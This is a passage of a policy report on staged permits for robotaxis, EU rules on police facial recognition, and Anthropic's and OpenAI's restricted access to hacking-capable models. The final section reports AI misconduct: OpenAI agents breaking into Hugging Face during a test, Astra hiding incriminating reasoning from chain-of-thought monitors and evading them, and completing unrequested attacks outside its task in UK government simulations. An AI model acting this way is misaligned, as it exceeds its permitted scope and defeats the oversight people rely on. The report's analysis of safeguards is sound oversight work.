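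The police have become a second source of information for the DMV. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* describes an officer in San Bruno who stopped a driverless car after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026, an officer can issue a notice to the company, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks the driving as dangerous.

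This notice is often called a ticket, but the DMV's rule attaches no fine to it. It is useful because the DMV hears about bad driving from somebody other than the company. In CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets under new DMV rules*, an engineering professor expects the notices to force companies to improve, while state senator Dave Cortese doubts that the new rules will change much in the short term. He has proposed limiting how many cars one remote operator may watch. Companies do face a fine for one specific failure, obstructing emergency services for more than 30 minutes, under a new rule reported in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026).

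Companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message.

The most useful change for conditional permission is probably the explicit power to restrict a permit without suspending it. The DMV can cut the size of a fleet, close certain areas or types of road to it, shorten its hours or require a person in the car. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet in August 2023, and it can now order such a cut.

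### Waymo's record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, went through the same stages as Cruise. Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018) reported that Waymo received California's first permit to test without a safety driver in October 2018, for a marked area and roads with speed limits of up to 65 mph. After Cruise was suspended, Waymo was the only company that could legally offer a robotaxi service in the state, according to The Truth About Cars' *California DMV Suspends Cruise Driverless Vehicle Permits*.

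In November 2025 the DMV expanded Waymo's approved area from the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and roughly the city of Los Angeles to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, CBS News reported. Waymo still needed the commission's approval to carry passengers in San Diego, where it now operates. A year later the company had more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles alone.

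Crash studies suggest that this growth has been good for safety. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, compared Waymo's crash rates without a safety driver up to January 2025 with estimated rates for human drivers on surface streets in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers.

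Waymo employees wrote the first study, and wrote the second with staff of the insurer Swiss Re, so neither is an outside review. Outsiders can check the crashes, because companies must report them to NHTSA, but the number of miles came from Waymo, and an error in that number would distort every rate. The estimates for human drivers are also uncertain, because people don't report many minor crashes. Such errors are unlikely to explain differences of 85% or more. However, 56.7 million miles is too few to compare deaths, and the data end before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public later in 2025.

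In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones on freeways in Arizona and California. The company stopped its freeway rides, and in June it recalled 3,871 cars for a software update, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. The cars later returned to the freeways. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* dates the next two incidents to 5 and 6 November. In the first, Waymo cars (three, by the DMV's count) drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101. In the second, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

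On 11 November the DMV declared an imminent hazard and barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers both deployment and driverless testing. Waymo can still sell rides on surface streets and test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel. In effect, the DMV sent Waymo back to the first stage for freeways. Waymo also restricted its freeway service in other states.

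The DMV acted five days after the second incident, although nobody had been hurt. In the Cruise case, the DMV took 22 days to act after a severe injury. This order was also much narrower than the Cruise order, perhaps because the dispute was about how the cars drove, not whether the company had told the truth.

The order also shows that an earlier correction had failed. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that, according to the DMV, the November incidents happened despite a previous restriction and the changes Waymo had made since May. To get the order lifted, Waymo must supply evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The rules let the company submit its own data as evidence and do not require an independent test.

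Waymo's cars have also had problems outside construction zones. The company recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had passed school buses that were letting children on or off. KTVU's *Waymo to stop driving on California freeways following DMV order* reports a federal investigation after further violations. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and that crash is also under investigation. In May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets. It filed two more recalls within days of the freeway order.

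None of this contradicts the crash studies, because a driverless car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still handle a few unusual situations badly. Those situations are too rare to affect the average much, which is a good reason to restrict a permit by road type or weather instead of relying on one overall safety score.

Waymo's record shows that staged permission can let a dangerous technology grow into a large and apparently safe service. It is weaker evidence that the stages made the service safe, because Cruise passed through the same stages. Much of the difference in the two companies' outcomes probably comes from their engineering and how openly they dealt with regulators.

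### Why the DMV could suspend these permits

Being able to count the cars helped the DMV. Each car has a licence plate, and the permit names the models and the places where they may drive. An official who sees a Waymo car on a California freeway with nobody at the wheel knows at once that something is wrong. The developer of a general-purpose AI model can count the copies on its own servers, but outsiders can't see them.

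The harm in the Cruise crash was also visible, with an injured woman, an ambulance crew and a car bearing the company's name on a city street. Even so, the DMV did not learn the most important fact from the company. A cyberattack may leave no sign of which AI model was used, so a regulator would depend on the developer for nearly all its information, as the DMV did for ten days in October 2023.

Finally, regulators had to order only one operator off the road. Cruise ran its own fleet and could call in every car. A company that offers a model only through its own servers is in a similar position, and the US government used export controls to suspend an AI model in 2026. Once a company publishes the weights, it can no longer withdraw every copy, so whether a regulator can suspend a model depends largely on how it was released.

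The freeway order also depended on a clear boundary between uses, which general-purpose models mostly lack. A car's software can detect whether the car is on a freeway, but a model asked to examine a program for flaws often can't tell whether the request comes from the program's owner or from a thief. A regulator could order a company to disable hacking and leave ordinary programming alone, but the order would work only as well as the classifier used to separate them.

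Suspending a robotaxi service also causes the public fairly little disruption, because passengers can take another car or a slower route. A model that thousands of businesses have built into their products would be much harder to switch off, and a regulator might hesitate for the same reason the FDA hesitates to withdraw a drug.

The DMV could also learn from near misses. Road workers and police saw Waymo's cars enter construction zones several times before anyone was hurt. By contrast, when somebody almost succeeds in misusing an AI model, the evidence is usually in a private conversation that only the user and the developer can read.

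## Live facial recognition by police under the EU AI Act

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with photographs on a watchlist and alerts police to possible matches. It can help police find a kidnapped child in a crowd, but they can also use it to identify people who attended a protest, and it scans everyone who passes in order to find a few people. The European Union's AI Act prohibits police from using it in public places except for a short list of purposes, and then only with approval from a court or another independent authority.

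Under the AI Act, police need a new permission for each live facial recognition search, and each permission is limited to a set time and area. California's driverless car permit, by contrast, lasts until somebody notices a problem and acts.

### What the Act prohibits

Article 5 of the Act bans "real-time remote biometric identification" in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. Remote biometric identification means identifying people, usually at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing features such as their face, voice or way of walking with those in a database. Most of the detail on how to apply the ban comes from the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, *Commission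 publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

The ban doesn't cover a passport gate that compares a traveller's face with her own passport, because the gate only verifies who she claims to be. It also doesn't apply at border crossings or in prisons, which don't count as publicly accessible. A bank that looks for fraudsters without instructions from the police is outside the ban too, though other rules apply to it. Police may run facial recognition on recorded footage after a significant delay, under lighter rules. To stop them from using a short pause to get around the ban, the European Commission treats a delay as significant at least when the person has probably left the place.

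The Act prohibits only the use of the technology. A company may sell such a system, and police may install cameras capable of facial recognition at a railway station, but the police need authorisation for each live search.

The Act allows exceptions for three purposes. Police can search for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. They can try to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They can also look for suspects in 16 categories of serious crime, including murder, rape and drug trafficking, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

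Police can use these exceptions only if their member state passes a law specifying which of the purposes and crimes it covers and who may grant authorisation. The state must notify the Commission of this law within 30 days. In states without such a law, police have had no exceptions since the ban took effect on 2 February 2025. A state can also adopt stricter rules than the Act's.

This design was a compromise. The European Parliament supported a full ban in June 2023 but gave it up in the final negotiations that December, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU*.

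### A search for a kidnapped child

Suppose a man abducts a seven-year-old girl from a playground, and a witness sees them drive off towards the central station. Suppose also that the country has passed a law allowing police to use live facial recognition to search for abducted children. The European Commission uses a similar example, a kidnapped child in a car, to illustrate a permitted search.

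The police first need a purpose on the Act's list, and searching for an abduction victim is one. If the girl had wandered off and nobody suspected a crime, different rules could apply. Some countries treat such searches as an administrative matter, which falls under general data protection law instead of the ban.

Under the necessity test, the police must then weigh the harm that the girl would probably suffer without the search against the effect on everyone whose face the cameras scan. They must also consider less intrusive methods, such as posting officers at the station exits. If they still need facial recognition, they must limit where, when and for whom they search. They couldn't normally search the whole city, but they might search the station and its car park until the last train leaves, with only the girl's photograph in the database. They could add the kidnapper's photograph if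 national law also allows searches for kidnapping suspects.

The police must also write a fundamental-rights impact assessment themselves before they first use the system. It describes, in general terms, the system and its database, how often the police expect to use it, whom it affects, what could go wrong, how officers will check its results, and how a misidentified person can complain. The details of the girl's case go into the request for authorisation.

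Police must also register the system in an EU database, in a secure section that the public can't see. In an emergency, they can start using the system first and register it afterwards. The European Commission suggests that a 24-hour deadline for registration might be reasonable when police use the system for a search during a live shooting.

Police who want to search for someone with live facial recognition send a reasoned request to a court or an independent administrative authority, whose decision binds them. The court or authority may approve the search only if objective evidence or clear indications show that it is necessary, proportionate and no wider than it has to be. A prosecutor supervising the investigation would probably not count as independent, according to the European Commission, which relies on an earlier Court of Justice ruling about access to personal data.

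If a kidnapper could reach a station in ten minutes, police may not have time to find a judge. Article 5, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lets them start without authorisation in a "duly justified situation of urgency" as long as they request it without undue delay and within 24 hours. The 24 hours start when the system makes its first comparison. The police must explain why they couldn't ask earlier, and they should keep the search to the absolute minimum until their request is decided.

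If the judge refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete everything the search produced, including the images of passers-by and any matches. They must also delete the watchlist if they built it only for this search. If they challenge the refusal, a trustee can keep the data until the final decision, and the police normally cannot access it during that time.

Officers still have to check any match the system reports. The Act forbids any decision based only on a match if it has an adverse legal effect on a person, as an arrest does.

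After the search, the police notify two national regulators, the market surveillance authority (which enforces the AI Act) and the data protection authority. These regulators report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes annual totals. The notifications can show how often police use the technology and how often judges approve it, but they leave out sensitive details of police operations, so they probably can't show whether a particular search was justified.

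The European Commission describes the result as a double assessment, because the police judge necessity once in general and the court judges it again for the specific search. The court's check is the outside review, and it happens before the harm, or within about a day in an emergency. Outside review is much less frequent in most of this report's other cases. A judge is well placed to ask whether a child is really missing and whether the search area is too large, but has to rely on the police's assessment to learn how often the system confuses one face with another. That assessment is based on documents from the system's manufacturer.

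### How the 2026 delay affects these conditions

Article 5 borrows several of its conditions from the part of the Act on "high-risk" systems, which covers facial recognition. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of that part. Article 5's ban was already in force, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the Omnibus does not suspend or defer it.

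The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the main high-risk requirements for systems such as facial recognition from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The effect on a police search differs by requirement.

| Condition | Where the Act sets it out | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed purpose, authorisation, 24-hour deadline, deletion | Article 5 | In force |
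| No arrest based only on a match | Article 5 | In force |
| Rights assessment | Article 5, with its contents in Article 27 | Still required for live police searches; Article 27 itself postponed |
| Registration | Article 5, with details in Article 49 | Still required; Article 49 not among the postponed articles |
| Two qualified people confirm each match | Article 14 | Postponed |
| Automatic record of when each search starts and ends | Articles 12 and 19 | Postponed |

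Police must still carry out the rights assessment because Article 5 makes it a condition of every authorised search. In 2025 the European Commission told police to follow Article 27 before it formally applied, and that reasoning should still hold now that the wait is longer. The Omnibus allows police to refer to their existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it, and requires the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire that simplifies the work.

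The absence of the two-person check matters more. Until that check applies, the Act forbids an arrest based only on a match but doesn't specify how carefully officers must check a match, so one officer glancing at two photographs might satisfy the rule. Even after 2027, national lawmakers can waive the two-person check where they consider it disproportionate.

In the urgent procedure, the European Commission expects police to use their system's logs to prove that they asked for authorisation within 24 hours. Until December 2027 the Act does not require the system to keep such logs, though a national law can. The manufacturer's duties to test for accuracy and document the results are also postponed, even though the rights assessment is supposed to draw on those documents. So although a judge can already demand a good reason for a search, they may have little reliable evidence about the system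 that will carry it out.

Police already using a system when the high-risk rules begin will have until 2 August 2030 to comply with them, unless the system's design changes significantly before then. This extension doesn't apply to Article 5.

### National laws and the Hungarian test

The number of lawful searches depends on how many states pass a law and what they put in it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* expects practice to diverge, because each state chooses its own purposes, crimes and authorising body, and the maximum sentence for the same crime can differ between countries. Some states have not passed detailed laws on how police handle biometric data in general. An article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law website, named Italy and the Netherlands as examples. The Commission has promised to publish the national laws on a website, which would let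 outsiders compare them.

Hungary tested the ban in a different way. In March 2025 its parliament prohibited assemblies that break the country's "child protection" law, which restricts what minors may see about homosexuality, and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attend such assemblies. The obvious target was Budapest Pride, whose participants risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500).

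A live search for people at a banned march would clearly break Article 5. Attending the march is not among the 16 categories of crime, and the penalty is a fine rather than four years in prison. National law cannot add to the listed purposes. One reason the European Commission gives for the ban is that surveillance may discourage people from assembling.

It is less clear whether the Hungarian searches count as real-time. Police send still images to a forensic institute, which compares them with a government database. If the institute answers the next day, the search is retrospective and the ban does not apply, but if it answers during the march, the search probably counts as real-time under the European Commission's test, since the marcher has not yet left. The Commission also says that covertly photographing someone with a phone and immediately searching a database may fall under the ban.

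The Act currently protects people much less from retrospective facial recognition than from live use. It has separate safeguards for retrospective searches. In its guide *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, expected these to start around mid-2026, but the Omnibus has since postponed them to December 2027. Until then, a government can avoid most of the Act's controls by waiting a few hours before identifying protesters, although data protection and human rights law still apply.

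The Budapest march went ahead on 28 June 2025 with more than 100,000 people, and police later announced that they would not fine those who attended. Without fines, there were none to challenge in court, so no such case could settle whether the searches would have broken Article 5. The episode also exposed a limit of authorising each use, because a government can discourage people from marching by announcing that it may identify them, without requesting a search that a judge could refuse.

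National authorities supervise police use, so the Act relies first on a state's own regulators and courts to resist a law passed by that state's parliament. The Court of Justice can overrule them, but only after a case reaches it. The European Commission also notes that courts may treat a state's facial recognition law as unenforceable if the state fails to notify the Commission of it in time.

### London without a dedicated law

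London's Metropolitan Police use live facial recognition far more freely than the EU AI Act allows. Officers park a van with cameras in a busy street and compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. No statute deals specifically with the technology, so the police rely on their general powers, within the limits of data protection, human rights and equality law.

London's Metropolitan Police carried out 203 live facial recognition deployments between September 2024 and September 2025 and scanned about 3.1 million faces, according to its own annual report. The system produced 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false. The deployments led to 962 arrests, nearly five per deployment and roughly one for every 3,300 faces scanned.

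About one in 315,000 faces scanned led to a false alert, while about one in 208 alerts was false. The second rate is more relevant to a person whom an officer has just stopped. Eight of the 10 false alerts involved Black people. Ten cases are too few to measure the difference between groups reliably, but the result is a good reason for somebody outside the police to test the system. The figures don't include wanted people who walked past without an alert.

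Most of these deployments would be illegal in the EU. The European Commission concludes that police may not scan everyone entering a city festival merely in the hope of finding people wanted for drug trafficking or sexual offences. They might be allowed to look for a particular drug trafficker if they had his photograph, a European arrest warrant and a reason to think he would come. The Act also rules out a live search for a shoplifter, whatever the chance of success.

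The EU's rule therefore has a real drawback, because some of the 962 people might have stayed free for longer if London had followed it. Others would probably have been caught by ordinary police work, and the figures don't show how many people are in each group. This drawback has to be weighed against the scanning of roughly 3,300 people for each arrest, nearly all of whom had done nothing to attract the attention of the police.

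The other big difference is that in London a senior police officer approves each deployment, so the permission holder reviews itself. Courts can intervene afterwards. In 2020, years after the deployments in question, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where.

In December 2025 the British government opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework for facial recognition. In January 2026, before any such law existed, it announced plans to increase the number of facial recognition vans from 10 to 50. Expanding first makes the law harder to write, because by then police forces will have vans, trained staff and arrests to defend.

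### Are the exceptions too wide, or the procedure too slow?

Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* reports rights groups' complaints that the exceptions for police weaken the ban. The exceptions cover many crimes, and some of their terms can be read broadly. The Verfassungsblog article argues that the word "targeted" is vague enough to let police identify people who are not formally suspects. The exception for preventing terrorism gives police the most discretion, since they may search for members of a group without knowing which of them plans to attack.

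Irina Orssich of the EU's AI Office replied that member states cannot negotiate how they implement the Act, though they can be stricter. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise considers the tight limits deliberate, because a state has to pass a law and an authority outside the police has to approve each search. The festival example supports this view, since it rules out the kind of deployment London police carry out about four times a week.

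This is a good answer for live searches if the courts follow the Commission's reading, but a poor one for searches of recorded footage, which gave the Hungarian government much of its freedom to act. The narrow definition of "real-time" probably threatens the ban more than the list of exceptions does.

Police can make the opposite complaint, that a kidnapper won't wait for a judge. The urgent procedure largely answers this, because officers can start at once and have up to 24 hours to request authorisation. But the state must first have a law allowing these searches, and the police must have completed a rights assessment, which they can't postpone even in an emergency. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that the official template for this assessment was still missing. A police force that hasn't prepared therefore can't search lawfully for the girl at the station, even if a judge would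 approve the search immediately. Forces can, however, complete the assessment months in advance.

Courts could also handle the number of requests. Even London's 203 deployments in a year would mean only about four requests a week, and most of them would not qualify under the EU's rules. Judges can review uses one by one because police searches are few and each has a purpose that officers can explain. A popular AI model may receive millions of requests a day, far too many to approve this way.

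## Restricted access to hacking capability at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI approve users rather than individual requests. Both companies have trained models that can find and exploit security flaws with little human help. They let vetted security teams use much of this capability and give everyone else a version that should refuse dangerous hacking work. Each company designed and runs its own scheme.

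Anthropic's and OpenAI's schemes are both much stricter with the customer than with the company. Each company vets outside users, such as a bank's security team, much as a pharmacist checks a thalidomide patient, but it decides for itself whether its own model is safe enough to release.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 but did not release it to the public. In the model's system card, which reports its safety tests, Anthropic attributed this decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities". The card's summary names no threshold that would have required it.

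Anthropic gave access for defensive work through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure critical software before attackers have equally capable models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic partly funded the work by committing up to $100 million in usage credits.

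Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers don't know about. As with the fictional Sieve, the benefit depends on repairs, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck. Many partners now also use the model to write patches and to check new software before they release it.

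The Glasswing page explains what partners should use the model for, but not how Anthropic checks that they do. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives more explicit terms for a later version. By default, the company keeps customers' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. This should help it spot patterns across many requests, or review past requests if it learns that somebody has stolen a login. But eligible customers who already have an agreement that Anthropic stores none of their data may keep that agreement for now. Anthropic is preparing automated monitoring that would run on data stored in these customers' own systems. Until that is ready, it presumably can't review their past requests.

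Anthropic quickly expanded the programme, inviting about 150 more organisations and bringing the total to roughly four times the original number, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a release. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview got Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, but US export controls temporarily interrupted their access.

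By November both product lines had reached version 5.2, and Anthropic states that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. In April, an outsider who wanted to misuse Mythos Preview first had to get access to it. Now anyone who can reliably jailbreak Fable 5.2, the public model, has much of the capability that Anthropic reserves for vetted users. Vetting still matters, but the filters on Fable 5.2 are now the main barrier against outsiders.

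### How OpenAI handled Astra

On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

"Critical" is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. The level below it is "High". In OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a High model can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for Critical, either of which is enough:

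- The model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- Given only a general goal, the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

Unlike a model rated Critical, one rated High may still need a skilled person to direct it. OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", so the rating requires judgement as well as test scores.

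Astra got a perfect score on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it made a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. It also succeeded against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in expert-led tests. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold.

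OpenAI had already acted on the suspicion by delaying parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. If its rule had required proof, the model could have stayed under lighter controls for another 25 days. Acting on suspicion is sensible for any trigger, because early evidence about a new capability is usually ambiguous.

OpenAI strengthened safeguards throughout training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a hacking test in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for the change. The company paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back one large run until 28 August.

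OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the controls on internal use. Before staff can use an Astra model, it must pass tests of whether it stays within its instructions. Staff use is then restricted for a period. Software monitors every task in which the model uses tools and alerts people who can stop it.

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the public version was limited to defensive tasks such as reviewing code, and would not create exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). OpenAI combines the model's trained refusals with classifiers and later analysis of suspicious activity, and applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky. On OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. About one in twelve requests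 got past Astra's refusals, but a real attacker would also have to get past the classifiers.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these filters might also stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI may ask a ChatGPT user to review the flagged action before continuing. If another company's software is running the task through OpenAI's API, the task stops.

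OpenAI's monitors partly depend on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This safeguard became less reliable as the model became more capable. According to the system card, Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers asked it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text.

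### Vetting through Daybreak

The same filters had been blocking both attackers and defenders. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models. To address this, OpenAI's Daybreak programme relaxes the refusals for vetted customers.

The first users of Astra's full hacking capability were a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that they included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, which OpenAI declined to name. By late November, OpenAI had settled on these levels of access:

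| Access | Astra | Specialised hacking models | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Standard safeguards | None | No application needed |
| Daybreak Blue | Standard safeguards, but fewer refusals on some other models | None | Individuals and organisations |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval | Organisations |

Blue covers work such as analysing malware and checking patches, and Red adds authorised attack testing and exploit development. OpenAI launched the most advanced of the specialised models on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set.

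OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains how an organisation gets in:

1. It fills in an intake form. OpenAI may ask about its security skills and the work it wants to do.
2. Persona, an identity-verification company, checks that the business is what it claims to be. OpenAI then makes its own checks.
3. OpenAI approves Blue, Red or both, for named users, models and projects.
4. An administrator at the organisation switches Daybreak on for those people, because it is off by default. Red customers must also use a central company login, and GPT-6 Cyber normally accepts requests only from internet addresses on an approved list.

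Individuals applying for Blue have to verify their identity and use a physical security key, which is more than most online services require. The key should make a stolen password useless on its own.

Vetted OpenAI customers may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell access. OpenAI makes them responsible for staying within these limits. The onboarding steps don't require customers to prove that they control a particular system, so an employee with approved access could still use the model on somebody else's network. OpenAI would have to detect this through monitoring.

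Neither the overview of Daybreak nor the onboarding guide gives an expiry date for approvals. OpenAI can add conditions later, as it did when it told existing individual users to meet new account-security requirements by 1 October or lose access. But a customer who passed the checks in August doesn't have to pass them again every few months, whereas a thalidomide patient needs a new test for each prescription, even if nothing has changed.

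OpenAI has opened Astra to defenders more slowly than it planned. On 1 September it expected to give Daybreak Blue customers the advanced features after the first testers. In late November those customers still had the same version of Astra as the public, and OpenAI said it was working on extending the features to them. The slower rollout is cautious, but most vetted defenders can't yet use Astra's strongest features.

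### The two schemes compared

| Question | Anthropic's Mythos models | OpenAI's Astra models |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule? | Anthropic's judgement of the model's capabilities | Meeting either Critical condition, or failing to rule it out |
| What is permitted, and for whom? | Advanced security work for vetted organisations; the filtered Fable models for the public | Defensive tasks for the public; authorised attack testing for Daybreak Red customers |
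| Which safeguards apply at which stage? | Vetting and data storage for selected users; filters at general release | Isolation and monitoring in training and internal use; vetting for selected users; refusals, classifiers and monitoring after release |
| Who reviews? | Anthropic vets customers and decides on release | OpenAI vets customers and decides on release |
| How often? | No interval in the access terms | With each major model, but no interval for Daybreak customers |
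| What happens when a safeguard fails? | No procedure in the access terms | Monitoring stops the task; OpenAI has also paused training and withheld a model |

OpenAI's trigger is better for outside review because a reviewer can run tests and argue that a model does or doesn't meet the published conditions, whereas a general judgement that a model is too capable is much harder to dispute.

Both schemes restrict access, but neither is fully a conditional permission. Customers' access depends on the company's checks, but the company can train and sell the model without passing an outside review.

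### Who decides at each company

Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI evaluates a model under its Preparedness Framework before deployment and then determines which safeguards it needs. Models rated High need safeguards before release, and those rated Critical also need them during development, since a system that can attack others on its own may do harm before any customer uses it.

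Under the April 2025 version of the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. That version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published plans for improving safety and on risk reports about Anthropic's models.

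The argument for this change is reasonable. If Anthropic stops and a less careful company continues, someone still builds the dangerous model, and Anthropic has less influence over how people use it. But every company in a close race can make the same argument, and then none of them pauses.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview weeks after dropping the pledge, so a company can hold back a model without having promised to. But Anthropic probably had a lead at the time, so it had less to lose by waiting. The policy would get a harder test if Anthropic had a dangerous model ready and a rival was already selling something similar.

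*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 study that quoted Amazon's rules, graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified the capabilities at which the company would pause development.

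These grades measure documents, and a company can behave better or worse than its document requires. They also predate Anthropic's new policy and OpenAI's decisions about Astra. Still, one of the things the study found missing was a commitment to pause at a stated capability level, and two months later Anthropic weakened its own commitment to pause.

### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The results appeared on 28 September 2026. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack against targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. No real system was involved.

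OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks with decoy targets nearby, to see whether a model would attack the decoys instead of solving the task. Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI described Astra as its most aligned model to date.

Both results can be right, because OpenAI counted attempts while AISI counted completed attacks, and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts. OpenAI had also built its test around the Hugging Face incident, so the test may have missed other ways a model can exceed its instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra may sometimes have recognised that it was being tested. On 9 September the company added to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

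Anyone who had seen only the decoy test results would have concluded that Astra was safer than Sol in this respect. Outside reviewers can correct such an impression by choosing different tests, even if they are no more honest than the company. In this case the public saw the reviewers' figures 25 days after the rollout began.

A later AISI test supported OpenAI's view of how capable the model is. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra, the next version released to the public, broke in on all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 runs that finished, and Sol never did. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI said the results supported the Critical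 rating for both Astra models.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI now treats the results as a minimum estimate of what these models can do. If a test takes five months to build and a model solves it on first use, a reviewer who must repeat the assessment soon runs out of ways to measure how much more dangerous the next model is.

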